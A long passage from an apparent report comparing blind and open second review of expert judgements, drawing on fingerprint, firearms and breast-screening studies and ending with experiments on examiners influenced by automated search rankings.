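No two examiners made the same false identification. This is the best evidence for blind verification, but it rests on few errors. The 2011 test included about 130 other examinations of the six falsely identified pairs, and none repeated the mistake. A blind verifier would therefore almost certainly have disagreed with the false identifications of those pairs. But six pairs cannot represent every kind of lookalike. If three in ten false identifications involved prints that fool many examiners, a sample of six would still include no such prints about 12% of the time.

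Even the six show hints of a common cause. They involved five marks, four of which came from galvanised metal that a technician had treated with superglue vapour and light grey powder. Only 18% of the marks in non-matching pairs came from galvanised metal treated this way. The treatment often leaves the ridges light instead of dark, on a complicated surface. Examiners wrongly matched one of the five marks to prints from two different people.

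A third test does contain a shared false identification. Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, sent marks to 109 examiners, who compared each mark with the finger and palm prints of three people. For one mark, 57 examiners identified the right finger, 26 wrongly excluded all three people and 11 called the comparison inconclusive. Three examiners matched it to the same finger of the same wrong person.

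Separate examiners can therefore make the same false identification. But even on this mark, a randomly chosen colleague checking one of the three would have repeated the error only about 2% of the time (2 of the other 96). If false identifications generally follow this pattern, a blind verifier will catch nearly all of them, but a laboratory that handles enough cases will still miss one.

### Why misses overlap more than false matches

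An examiner can exclude a print because of a single discrepancy but needs many matching features to identify one. If a finger twists as it touches a surface, the ridges in the mark can appear to flow in a different pattern, and every examiner sees the same apparent discrepancy. In the 2011 test, 13 of 29 examiners excluded a matching pair whose mark had probably been twisted in this way, and 15 of 18 excluded another matching pair whose known print was badly distorted. No examiner identified either pair as a match. If one examiner had excluded the second pair, a blind verifier would have agreed about 82% of the time, so adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little with prints like these.

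To make a false identification, an examiner must see agreement in many places where there is none, and two examiners seldom do this in the same way. Examiners also consider a false identification worse than a miss. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a palm-print test in which 226 examiners wrongly excluded 9.5% of matching pairs, and notes that examiners' thresholds favour avoiding false identifications, even though this means more misses. An examiner who cannot decide about a lookalike can answer inconclusive, as most did for the sixth pair in the 2011 test. Hard non-matches therefore tend to make examiners hesitate, while distorted matches can lead several examiners to the same confident mistake.

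The correlation is as low as 0.11 because most misses are not of the twisted-finger kind. In the 2011 test, misses occurred on half of the matching pairs that examiners compared. *Factors associated with latent fingerprint exclusion determinations* (2017) also reports that erroneous exclusions were spread widely across prints and examiners, though poor marks and difficult comparisons affected accuracy.

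To catch these misses, a laboratory has to have second examiners verify exclusions as well as identifications. Many laboratories don't, partly because there are so many exclusions. Verifying only identifications guards against false identifications, which are rarer than false exclusions but more likely to put an innocent person in prison.

Examiners' difficulty ratings are only a partial guide to which comparisons need verification. Examiners were more often wrong about exclusions they found difficult, but they rated 13 of 450 erroneous exclusions "very easy" or "obvious". Only two of the six false identifications seemed difficult to the examiner who made them, so a laboratory that verified only the comparisons its examiners found difficult would not have checked the other four.

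Ulery and colleagues found that when one examiner identifies and another excludes, the exclusion is more often the mistake. The identification is more often the mistake if nearly all comparisons involve different people, as can happen when examiners work through a database's candidate list. An arbiter who routinely favours the more cautious examiner will therefore be right in some laboratories and wrong in others.

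### One examiner who made most of the errors

In the 2025 test, one participant made most of the false identifications. Allowing for rounding, 0.2% of the 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs is between 17 and 28 errors. That participant therefore made at least nine errors on about 80 non-matching pairs, a rate of at least 11%. The other 155 examiners had a combined rate of about 0.1%, so the 0.2% average is not a good estimate for them or for that participant.

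The difference is larger when expressed as a likelihood ratio. Examiners correctly identified 62.6% of matching pairs, so at the average false-positive rate, an identification multiplies the odds of a true match by about 300. An identification from one of the other 155 examiners multiplies the odds by more than 500. If the unusual participant identified true matches as often as everyone else, that person's identifications multiply the odds by 6 at most, so a court that hears only the average error rate learns little about the examiner who is testifying.

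If one examiner applies a much lower standard than everyone else, the absence of shared errors is unsurprising, because colleagues will not repeat that examiner's mistakes. Most of the false identifications in the 2025 test therefore show that a second examiner can catch an unreliable colleague, but they are weaker evidence about similar-looking prints that might fool two careful examiners.

Blind verification works well against an unreliable first examiner if the verifier has ordinary standards. An unreliable verifier, however, will confirm at least one in nine false identifications. Rotating verifiers limits the damage any one of them can do, and comparing their separate answers shows who disagrees unusually often. A weak examiner does not by itself raise the correlation between examiners' errors, but two weak examiners paired together will still make more joint errors.

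### Verifiers who knew an earlier conclusion

All these examiners worked without seeing anyone else's answer. The Miami-Dade researchers then tested verification, using answers from the earlier rounds. Some participants received another examiner's identification, including the person and the finger or palm the mark supposedly came from, and marked "agree", "disagree" or "inconclusive". Others received both an identification and a second examiner's verification of it, and had to verify it again.

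Pacheco and colleagues call these conditions unbiased and biased. Both are open review in the sense used here, because every verifier knew at least one earlier conclusion. The study compares verifiers who knew one conclusion with verifiers who knew two, so it cannot show whether hiding the conclusion helps.

| | One earlier conclusion shown | Two earlier conclusions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Different marks used | 25 | 37 |
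| Average quality rating of marks (0–21) | 14.15 | 13.85 |
| Responses that concerned a false identification | 15 of 532 (3%) | 85 of 329 (26%) |
| False identifications upheld | 0 of 15 | 3 of 85 (3.5%) |
| Correct identifications upheld | 487 of 517 (94.2%) | 178 of 244 (73.0%) |
| Correct identifications called inconclusive | 15 of 517 (2.9%) | 51 of 244 (20.9%) |
| Correct identifications rejected | 15 of 517 (2.9%) | 15 of 244 (6.1%) |

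Participants had made 42 false identifications in the earlier rounds. The researchers sent 17 of them to 14 participants for ordinary verification and received 15 responses, none of which upheld the error. Verifiers who saw two earlier conclusions upheld three false identifications in 85 responses (3.5%). This difference does not establish that seeing a second conclusion caused those three errors, because at the same rate, 15 ordinary verifications would still contain no upheld errors more than half the time.

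The difference was more striking for correct identifications, which verifiers upheld 94.2% of the time after seeing one earlier conclusion but only 73.0% after seeing two. Most of the drop came from inconclusive answers. Copying would produce the opposite pattern. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that the two earlier conclusions biased the verifiers, but the two conditions also used different sets of marks, though with similar average quality ratings. In addition, about one response in four concerned a false identification in the second condition, compared with one in 35 in the first, which gave verifiers in the second condition good reason to doubt correct identifications too.

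Many of the errors were also easy to spot. In 35 of the 42 false identifications, the examiner seems to have made a clerical slip, such as writing down the left index finger instead of the right one. A verifier who looks at the named finger will usually see at once that it does not fit. The other seven looked like real misjudgements, though the researchers could not be certain which errors were clerical. An earlier exercise has the same weakness. Wertheim, Langenburg and Moenssens (2006), in *Report of Latent Print Examiner Accuracy During Comparison Training Exercises*, counted 61 wrong identifications among the 5,861 made by experienced participants, and 59 of the 61 were clerical. Pacheco and colleagues describe a follow-up in which 16 verifiers each received eight correct identifications and two errors, and upheld none of the errors.

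These results still limit how much copying is plausible, at least in tests. A verifier who copied the earlier answer in 80% of cases, as in the worked example, would have upheld at least 80% of the false identifications. Only three of 85 were upheld, so a copying rate much above 10% is implausible. In the condition with two earlier conclusions, a further "agree" was about 21 times as likely for a correct identification as for a false one (73.0% divided by 3.5%). This ratio depends on only three upheld errors, so the real figure could be several times higher or lower. It would probably be lower if the errors involved closely similar prints instead of clerical mistakes.

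Pacheco and colleagues also report that error rates fell between the first examination and ordinary verification, from 3.0% to zero for false identifications and from 7.5% to 2.9% for erroneous exclusions. The second examiner's judgement explains only part of this improvement. First examiners searched the prints of three people, while verifiers compared the mark with one person's. Verifiers also received a matching pair only after somebody had correctly identified it, which removed the hardest pairs.

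The researchers also sent some participants their own earlier answers to verify, without saying whose they were. In ordinary verification, participants upheld five of their own 16 false identifications, but none of the 15 made by other people. The numbers are small, and participants may have remembered some marks. Still, this result, like the seven-month retest, suggests that much of the value of a second review comes from having a different person do it.

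### Which way a known conclusion pushes

If verifiers tend to follow a colleague, they should do so most when the colleague is famous. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, tested this on 43 fingerprint experts, partly at a professional conference. All judged the same six pairs of prints. The 15 experts in the control group received no other information. Another 12 saw a conclusion for each pair from an unnamed but competent examiner. The remaining 16 heard that the conclusions came from an internationally recognised expert and a real case, and received a copy of an official report.

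The experts who saw conclusions gave fewer definite answers than the control group and were less inclined to make identifications. The worksheets presented four of the six pairs as identifications, although only three pairs matched, so at least one of the suggested identifications was false. According to Pacheco and colleagues' account of the experiment, all four expert errors came from the control group. The original paper's abstract is less clear and attributes the four errors to experts who had seen the biasing material.

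When untrained students took part in the same experiment, they followed the famous expert's opinion towards a match, whereas fingerprint experts had backed away from one. The 86 students made 24 false identifications, ten of them in the group that heard the opinion. Nine of those ten concerned the same pair, a close non-match from a database search. Students in that group made only one erroneous exclusion, compared with 11 in the control group. The result should worry organisations whose second reviewers have little training in the task, as may happen when they give AI flags to whichever staff are available.

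The experts may have been cautious because they suspected a trap. A researcher who hands out a famous colleague's answer at a conference is probably testing something. They may also have felt that they needed more evidence to disagree with a famous expert, and chosen "inconclusive" to avoid doing so. Only the suspicion of a trap would disappear in everyday work. If the experts were reluctant to disagree, knowing the earlier conclusion would still bias a verifier, and a laboratory that treats "inconclusive" as no objection would miss a warning.

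In *Cognitive and contextual influences in determination of latent fingerprint suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim (2013) largely avoided the problem of suspicion by hiding the experiment in what 24 experienced examiners believed was casework. The examiners judged whether marks were suitable for comparison, unsuitable or questionable. A line of text above each mark gave another examiner's supposed verdict, either "suitable" or "unsuitable". Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues varied these verdicts regardless of the marks' actual quality, except for the clearest cases, which they left out of the analysis.

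Examiners called 23.0% of the suitable marks unsuitable when the text said "unsuitable", compared with 16.5% when it said "suitable". Across all the marks in the analysis, the figures were 49% and 45%. The share of marks that examiners called suitable hardly changed. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues conclude that a colleague's "unsuitable" swayed examiners but "suitable" did not. However, no examiners judged the marks without a label in this experiment, so the word "suitable" may also have made examiners less willing to reject a mark.

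The effect is about what would result if examiners copied the colleague's "unsuitable" in 7% of cases, far below the 80% in the worked example. Its direction still matters, because a mark that two examiners call unsuitable goes no further, so no later verifier can recover the match. As with the experts at the conference, the known opinion had its clearest effect when it favored doing nothing.

In another experiment, the same 24 examiners received an email about a major case. It said that a colleague had identified a pair of prints and asked for a second opinion. The prints did match, but the marks ranged from borderline to highly unsuitable. Only two examiners confirmed the identification. One excluded a match, six answered inconclusive and 15 said that a print, or the area the two prints had in common, was unsuitable. The experiment had no comparison group that was not told of the colleague's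 identification, and it did not test whether examiners would reject a false one. Still, most of the examiners did not confirm the identification just because a colleague had made it.

The known print influenced examiners more than the colleague's conclusion did. When examiners saw borderline marks alone, they called 32.5% suitable. When they saw a mark beside a known print, Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues counted any definite answer, match or non-match, as judging the mark suitable. Examiners gave a definite answer in 57.3% of cases when the print did not match and 21.0% when it did. Some marks may be good enough to rule out a very different print but not to identify anyone, so part of this gap may reflect sound judgement. The known print may also draw attention to apparent differences that are only smudges. A blind verifier who receives both images at once is open to the same influence as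 the first examiner. The Dutch police require both examiners to analyse the mark before they see the known print, which addresses a source of shared error that hiding the colleague's conclusion does not.

### A changed story about the case

The best-known experiments on bias in fingerprint work changed the background information that examiners received about the prints, rather than giving them a colleague's verdict. In 2006 Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The researchers told them it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Brandon Mayfield. Three examiners said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original identification.

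In a second experiment that year, Dror and Charlton gave each of six examiners eight pairs of prints from the examiner's own past cases. Half the pairs came with a misleading story, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed four of their 24 earlier decisions on pairs with a story and two of 24 on pairs without one.

When Ulery's team retested examiners after seven months, without any story about the prints, the examiners failed to repeat about one in ten of their identifications and exclusions, mostly by switching to inconclusive. At that rate, we would expect about two changes in 24 decisions, and four in 24 is not clearly different. The four changes in five in the Mayfield experiment are much harder to explain by inconsistency. They are good evidence that a strong enough story can change an expert's reading of the same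 prints, but five people are too few to estimate how often it would.

That story also pushed examiners away from a match, because they were told they were looking at a notorious mistake. An investigator who mentions a confession pushes them toward one. The 2006 experiments do not establish how often such a remark turns a correct exclusion into a false identification.

### The missing comparison of blind and open verification

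Taken at face value, the tests give some support to practitioners who trust a competent second examiner. Examiners working separately repeated almost none of each other's false identifications, and verifiers who knew the earlier conclusion upheld very few. If knowing the conclusion generally overrode verifiers' own judgement, the Miami-Dade verifiers should have upheld many more. But the blind and open review figures come from different examiners and prints, and many of the errors shown to open verifiers were slips that anybody could catch. No test gave the same difficult false identification to two similar groups and hid the earlier conclusion from only one.

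OSAC took a similar view of the research in September 2025, when it approved a statement that no complete, well-designed and published study had examined the costs and benefits of blind and open verification for fingerprints. It knew of one attempt, a 2021 comparison by Grilli, Heinrich and Black, which remained unpublished and would not have answered all of OSAC's questions. OSAC gave such research medium priority. Its documents recommend blind verification in several circumstances, but it acknowledges that it has no data to support those recommendations. If research showed that the benefit justified the extra cost, OSAC might change "should" to "shall", making blind verification a requirement.

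## Blind and open second review in routine casework and breast screening

Several organisations have compared blind and open second review in their everyday work. The forensic comparisons report only how often examiners disagreed, while the breast screening comparisons also report how many cancers readers found and missed.

### Firearms casework

Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. In 2020 Mattijssen and colleagues published a field study of how these examiners reviewed one another's conclusions in real cases. One examiner proposed a conclusion about the strength of the evidence. A second examiner then reviewed the case, either with access to the first examiner's conclusion and interpretation (open review) or without it (blind review). If the two disagreed, they discussed the case before the laboratory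 reported a final conclusion.

According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, which helps defence lawyers with scientific evidence, examiners disagreed about 42.3% of the proposed conclusions in the blind procedure and 12.5% in the open one. The odds of disagreement were therefore about five times higher when the second examiner was blind (0.73 compared with 0.14).

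If open reviewers copied the first conclusion in some cases and otherwise judged as the blind reviewers did, they would have to copy about 70% of the time to produce this drop. That is close to the 80% in the worked example and far above the 10% or so that the Miami-Dade fingerprint test allows. The difference from the fingerprint test may be because the firearms examiners were judging how strong the evidence was, and it is easier to give way on a question of degree than to accept a fingerprint match to the wrong finger. Two firearms examiners could agree that the same gun probably fired both cartridge cases and still disagree about how firmly to say so.

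More disagreement does not by itself mean more accuracy, since a second examiner who guessed at random would also disagree often. At the rates in the study, blind reviewers would dispute 423 of 1,000 proposed conclusions and open reviewers 125, a difference of 298. If the first examiner was wrong in most of those 298 cases, open review missed many errors. If the first examiner was right in most of them, blind review led to many unfounded objections, some of which may have changed a good conclusion to a worse one. Open reviewers may also have agreed for a good reason, having read the first examiner's interpretation and noticed a mark they would otherwise have overlooked. The study used casework with no known answers, so its figures fit all these explanations.

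The study provides good evidence that the open reviewers' agreement was not independent. If they had judged independently, they should have disagreed about as often as the blind reviewers did. The blind procedure may have had harder cases, which would explain some of the gap, but they would have to be far harder to explain all of it.

Even after blind review, a conclusion proposed by a higher-status examiner had about 2.5 times the odds of becoming the final one. In *Interpol review of forensic firearm examination 2019–2022*, Mattijssen, Kerkhoff and colleagues (2023) describe this as an effect on the discussion, in which reporting examiners had more influence than non-reporting ones. That may have improved the results if the reporting examiners were more accurate, but again nobody could check whether they were. Either way, even when two examiners reach their conclusions independently, one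 person's view can determine the final conclusion once they discuss the case.

### Whether open verification is "worse than ineffective"

The fivefold difference is Scurich and Albright's main empirical support for calling open verification "worse than ineffective". They know of no other empirical study of verification in firearms examination. The casework figures support their claim that open verification gives a false impression of independent agreement, but cannot support their claim that it reinforces errors. They acknowledge that the study did not assess whether verification improves accuracy.

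Scurich and Albright also write that the difference between blind and open review was larger when the first examiner had higher status, for example because only that examiner was allowed to testify in court. They call this clear evidence of bias. Mattijssen and colleagues' own later summary links status only to the outcome of the discussion. An examiner who gives way in a discussion may be deferring to rank or may have heard a better argument.

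In 2023, Collaborative Testing Services sent firearms examiners a sample bullet and four others, and asked which of the four came from the same gun as the sample. None did. One came from a different type of gun and was easy to rule out. For the other three, examiners wrongly declared a match 19.2% of the time and answered "inconclusive" about half the time. One examiner who made this mistake reported that a colleague in the same laboratory, who knew the examiner's conclusion, had verified it and agreed without further discussion.

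This confirms that an open verifier can let a false match through, but a blind verifier might have done the same. If a colleague had judged these bullets separately and made errors at the average rate, the chance of repeating the false match would have been about one in five. It could have been higher, because the test sets varied and a colleague in the same laboratory would have looked at the same set, including any misleading marks. A member of the committee that investigated the results bought two sets and found that only one had bullets with enough detail for a definite answer.

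Whether a second signature does harm depends on how people interpret it. Suppose an open reviewer copies the first reviewer's answer 70% of the time and otherwise has the error rates from the worked example. This reviewer confirms 73% of the false flags that the first reviewer confirmed and 97% of the true ones, so the second "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1.3. The review still stops about a quarter of the false flags that reach it. But a court that believes the reviewers were independent will multiply the odds by 9 instead of 1.3, and so overstate them almost sevenfold. Open verification could well be worse than no verification in that court, but it probably isn't in a laboratory that uses it only to catch slips and tells nobody that the second opinion is independent.

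Scurich and Albright want laboratories to make any verification blind, but this is hard to do properly. *Blind Verifications Assessment* (2025), from OSAC's firearms subcommittee, states that most attempts so far have not been completely blind. The subcommittee gives research on the subject high priority, and asks how blind a verification needs to be and whether comparison software could play a part.

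### Six months of blind verification at a US Army laboratory

For six months, examiners at the US Army Criminal Investigation Laboratory blindly verified every fingerprint comparison conclusion in live casework, a broader trial than most (Wortman, 2018, *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications*). The verifier received the marks and the known prints that the first examiner had compared, but not the first examiner's annotations or conclusion. The laboratory also withheld whether the known prints came from a database search and whether they belonged to, for example, the victim. The verifier could ask about facts that mattered to the comparison, such as the surface the mark was on.

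The two examiners then compared their conclusions, and the laboratory recorded each difference and resolved it under its usual procedure. Examiners verified exclusions and inconclusive results as well as identifications, so a request for verification did not reveal what the first examiner had concluded. This avoids the problem in Detroit, where the second analyst knows that the first has found a candidate.

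The trial was meant to compare blind and open verification by how often the examiners' conclusions conflicted and how long the work took. Wortman's published abstract gives no figures for either, and there seems to be no full report. Full results would at least have shown how much staff time blind verification takes, which a laboratory can measure without knowing the true answers.

### Dutch breast screening, where either reader could recall a woman

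In European breast screening, two readers usually examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). A reader who sees something suspicious asks for a *recall* for further tests. The *positive predictive value* is the share of recalled women in whom those tests find cancer. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due. Researchers add interval cancers to those found at screening to estimate sensitivity. The estimate is imperfect because some interval cancers were invisible or not yet present at screening.

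Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, found only one earlier study that directly compared blind and open second reading in a screening programme. Klompenhouwer and colleagues followed 87,487 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands between 2009 and 2011. The programme alternated monthly between showing the second reader the first reader's decision and hiding it. A woman went for further tests if either reader requested them.

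Sensitivity was 83% with blind reading and 76% with open reading. If blinding made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred such studies. There were 1.5 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations with blind reading and 2.1 with open reading. Blind reading also found more cancers at screening, 7.4 per 1,000 compared with 6.5, though chance could more easily explain that difference on its own.

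Blind reading led to 4.4 more recalls per 1,000 women than open reading. About 0.9 of these, or one in five, led to a cancer diagnosis, which is close to the average for all recalls in the programme (22% with blind reading and 23% with open reading). *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* (2015) reports that blind reading also led to more biopsies, including more that turned out benign.

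Switching every month guards against slow changes in equipment, staff or the women who attend, since each arrangement covers both the early and late parts of the study. It is weaker than assigning each woman at random, because the months can differ in other ways. The readers also knew which arrangement applied, and first readers may read differently when they know a colleague will see their decision.

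### English breast screening, where disagreements went to arbitration

Cooper and colleagues studied a much larger group, 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014. The data came from a trial on whether readers tire and perform worse as they work through a batch, so the trial did not assign centres to blind or open reading. Fourteen centres usually blinded the second reader, 23 usually did not, and six did both. The second reader was blinded for 34% of the women. All centres sent disagreements to arbitration by either a third reader or a group.

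When the first reader asked for a recall, blinded second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time and unblinded ones 33.0%. When the first reader did not, both kinds of second reader asked for one about 1.7% of the time. Seeing a colleague's recall apparently made second readers more likely to ask for one, while seeing a colleague's "no recall" made no noticeable difference. Cooper and colleagues found the same pattern in statistical models that allowed for the woman's age, whether this was her first screening, the centre and the reader.

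Influence from the first reader's visible decision explains this difference better than local habits do, although habits could account for some of it because the blinded and unblinded readers mostly worked at different centres. Second readers at the open centres did not recall more of the women whom the first reader had passed, as they should have if they were simply quicker to recall. The first readers' recalls at open centres were also less likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, which should have given second readers more reason to disagree with them.

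The published counts can also be used to estimate how much a second recall adds to the first. For the women whom the first reader recalled, the table shows how often the second reader agreed, separating those in whom tests later found cancer from those in whom they did not.

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with recall, cancer found | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| Agreed with recall, no cancer found | 55% | 62% |
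| Likelihood ratio of the second recall | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Error correlation on women with no cancer found | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Seeing the first decision has about the same effect as if second readers copied a recall 15% of the time. This is much less than in the firearms study, but it mainly affects recalls that turn out to be unnecessary, because second readers would have agreed anyway with nearly all the recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis.

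The table also shows that blinding did little to make the readers' errors independent here. Blinded second readers still agreed with more than half of the unnecessary recalls, although they recalled only about 4% of all women in whom nobody found cancer. The error correlation of 0.56 is about five times the 0.11 found for fingerprint misses. A harmless lump may look suspicious to any competent reader, so two readers who both ask for more tests may both be acting sensibly.

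The overlap may be even higher for misses. Assuming neither blinded reader asked for a recall in the interval cancers that the programme missed, the correlation between their decisions on women with cancer was about 0.7. That figure partly reflects tumours that no reader could have seen. The assumption may also be wrong, because in some of these cancers one reader may have wanted a recall that the arbiters decided against.

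### Recalls, cancers and confounding in England

After arbitration, the English centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% without blinding. In Cooper and colleagues' model, blinding multiplied the odds of recall by 0.923 for a 60-year-old at her first screening (95% credible interval 0.864 to 0.986) and by 0.871 for a woman of the same age who had attended before. The positive predictive value was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without it.

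Blinding made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. It multiplied the odds of finding one by an estimated 1.029, but the credible interval ran from 0.970 to 1.089, so the effect could be a small loss or a modest gain. When Cooper and colleagues added interval cancers from the following three years, sensitivity was almost identical, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

The lower recall rate is weaker evidence for blinding than it seems. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), although they had no earlier decision to copy in either group. Final recalls were 78% of the first readers' recalls in both groups. The first readers' positive predictive value was also higher in the blinded group (15.8% compared with 14.5%), and this difference was proportionally as large as the one after arbitration. The cause of the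 difference between the groups was therefore already present before the second reader opened the case.

Cooper and colleagues suggest several explanations. Centres that use blinding may have more experienced readers or serve different women. First readers may decide differently when they know a colleague will see their decision, and regular independent reading may train them. Only the last two would be effects of blinding. The six centres that used both arrangements also recalled fewer women with blinding (odds ratio 0.883), so differences between centres are less likely to explain everything. But readers or managers chose when to use blinding at those centres.

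The blinding was also imperfect. The software replaced the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", but second readers could still look it up in the paper notes. Cooper and colleagues think this was rare in such a busy service. Second readers could also change the setting during their session, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that UK reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves. If some readers in the blinded group saw the first decision, the study understates the influence of seeing it.

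### Why blinding raised recalls in one country and lowered them in the other

Blind reading was associated with more recalls in the Netherlands and fewer in England. The main reason for the difference is probably how each programme handled disagreements between readers.

In the Dutch study, a first reader's recall was final, so the second reader could change the outcome only by recalling a woman whom the first reader had not recalled. Open reading could therefore reduce recalls if the first reader's "no recall" discouraged the second reader from recalling her, and cancers that only the second reader would have found would go undetected.

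An analysis of 84,927 examinations from the programme fits this account. With blind reading, 830 of the 1,452 recalls came from only one of the two readers, compared with 346 of 1,188 with open reading. Recalls that both readers wanted rose from 622 to 842. It appears that Dutch second readers followed their colleagues in both directions, but that only their reluctance to recall a woman without their colleague's agreement affected the total.

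In England, a woman was usually recalled if both readers recommended it, although some centres sent even these cases to arbitration to limit the number of recalls. If the second reader disagreed with the first reader's recall, an arbiter could cancel it. A second reader who followed the first therefore removed a check on unnecessary recalls. Blinding restored that check by sending more of the first reader's recalls to arbitration.

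The rule may also explain why a colleague's "no recall" did not deter English second readers from recommending recall. In England, if only the second reader wanted a recall, the case went to an arbiter. In the Dutch study, the second reader could send the woman to hospital without anyone else's agreement, so a colleague's contrary opinion may have carried more weight. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two countries differ in other ways, including how often they screen.

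Klompenhouwer's team tested the effect of arbitration on the Dutch mammograms. For each disagreement, a randomly assigned third reader decided afterwards whether the woman should have been recalled. The table compares the results projected from these decisions, as Cooper and colleagues report them, with what happened in the two programmes. Each cell gives the blind-reading result first, then the open-reading result.

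| | Netherlands, every disagreement recalled | Netherlands, projected arbitration | England, actual arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% / 2.9% | 2.2% / 2.3% | 3.96% / 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 7.4 / 6.5 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 8.8 / 8.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 22% / 23% | 31.2% / 27.5% | 22.1% / 20.6% |
| Sensitivity | 83% / 76% | 76% / 73% | 82.4% / 82.6% |

With arbitration, blind reading no longer led to more recalls than open reading in the Dutch data, and its positive predictive value rose above that of open reading, as in England. This is the best evidence that the rule for disagreements matters, because the mammograms and the first two readers were the same. However, the third readers knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, and Cooper and colleagues note that nobody statistically tested the projected difference between blind and open reading.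 Sensitivity cannot be compared between the countries because the Dutch researchers counted interval cancers for two years and the English researchers counted them for three.

In the Dutch programme, arbitration would also have lowered the sensitivity of blind reading from 83% to 76%, about the level of open reading without arbitration. The third readers would have cancelled many unnecessary recalls, but also some recalls of women whose cancer only one reader had noticed.

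A programme can avoid some of this loss by sending only the least suspicious cases to arbitration. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, studied disagreements in which the reader who wanted a recall had rated the image BI-RADS 0, a category that calls for more tests but carries a fairly low risk of cancer. They found that arbitrating these cases lowered the recall rate without lowering cancer detection or sensitivity.

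### What a second reader contributes

A second reader finds cancers that the first missed, whether the second reading is blind or open. The largest evaluation is by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2018), who used the same English trial as Cooper and colleagues. They compared double reading with arbitration to what the first reader alone would have produced, and found that double reading detected more cancers and recalled fewer women.

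In the counts that Cooper and colleagues published for the 1.1 million women, the first readers asked for 58,863 recalls, which included 8,783 women with a cancer that the programme went on to detect. After the second reading and arbitration, the centres recalled 45,768 women, 22% fewer than the first readers had requested, and found 9,656 cancers, 10% more than the first readers had flagged. The second readers found the additional cancers, while arbitration removed many of the unnecessary recalls.

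This comparison slightly understates how well first readers did. If a first reader recalled a woman with cancer but the arbiters overruled the recall, her cancer does not count among those the first reader found, because no test confirmed it at the time. First readers also knew that someone else would check the images, and might have been more careful or recalled more women if they had worked alone.

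Differences in skill may also account for part of the gain. Second readers found 873 cancers that the first reader had not recalled, while first readers found 313 that the second had not. Second readers did better whether or not they were blinded, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that more senior staff tended to read second. If so, a programme could get that part of the gain by having the better reader read alone.

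In a later Dutch screening study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) measured what the second reader added when every disagreement led to a recall. Among 99,013 examinations, the first reader recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. A blinded second reader recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13%, a little more than in England, but increased recalls by 21% instead of reducing them.

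Cancer turned up in 13% of the second reader's additional recalls, compared with 21% of the first reader's recalls. This difference is to be expected, since the first reader had already recalled most of the obvious cases. About three quarters of the additional recalls were for low-suspicion findings, and most of the women involved needed only further imaging, not a biopsy.

The benefit to women of finding these additional cancers is less certain. In the Dutch study, 59% of the invasive cancers that only the second reader found were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that cancers detected only by the second reader were smaller, of lower grade and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Finding a small tumour early may save a life, but some such tumours would never have caused harm, and treating them does not help the patient.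 The number of additional cancers, like the number of additional disagreements, therefore does not fully measure what a second reviewer achieves.

Blinding also did not make the Dutch readers fully independent. They could not see each other's decisions, but both could see the opinion of the mammographer, who took the images and noted whether she would recall the woman. That opinion could have swayed both readers in the same direction.

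A supervising radiologist also reviewed the case when a mammographer would have recalled a woman whom both radiologists had passed. These reviews led to 22 more recalls and found six more cancers. Coolen and colleagues left these out of their comparison of one reader with two.

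## Experiments in which the first opinion comes from a machine

In the Dutch screening study, the two radiologists could not see each other's decisions, but both could see the mammographer's opinion. Reviewers of an AI flag are in a similar position because they all know what the machine concluded. Researchers have measured how far people follow the machine by removing its output, or by changing the output while keeping the images the same.

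### The order of a candidate list

In 2012 Dror and colleagues tested whether the order of results from an automated fingerprint search affects examiners' conclusions. They gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 candidate lists during normal casework, an average of 160 each, and varied the position of the true match among the 15 prints on a list.

The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or answered "inconclusive". False identifications were more common near the top of the list, and examiners sometimes made them when the true match was further down. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that examiners also spent more time on whichever print came first and identified it more often, whether or not it was the true match.

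Outside the experiment, examiners have good reason to start at the top of the list, because the software usually puts the true match there if the database contains it. The researchers removed this link between rank and true match, so their error rates probably overstate those for ordinary lists. The habit of starting at the top does most harm when the true source is not in the database, because the closest lookalike is then listed first.

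In the fingerprint tests with known answers, separate examiners almost never repeated one another's false identifications, but those examiners had no ranked list. Two examiners given the same ranked list would probably focus most on the same lookalike, so their errors might overlap more. The Dutch police reduce this risk by sending verifiers a single print instead of the list.

### Labels on pairs of faces

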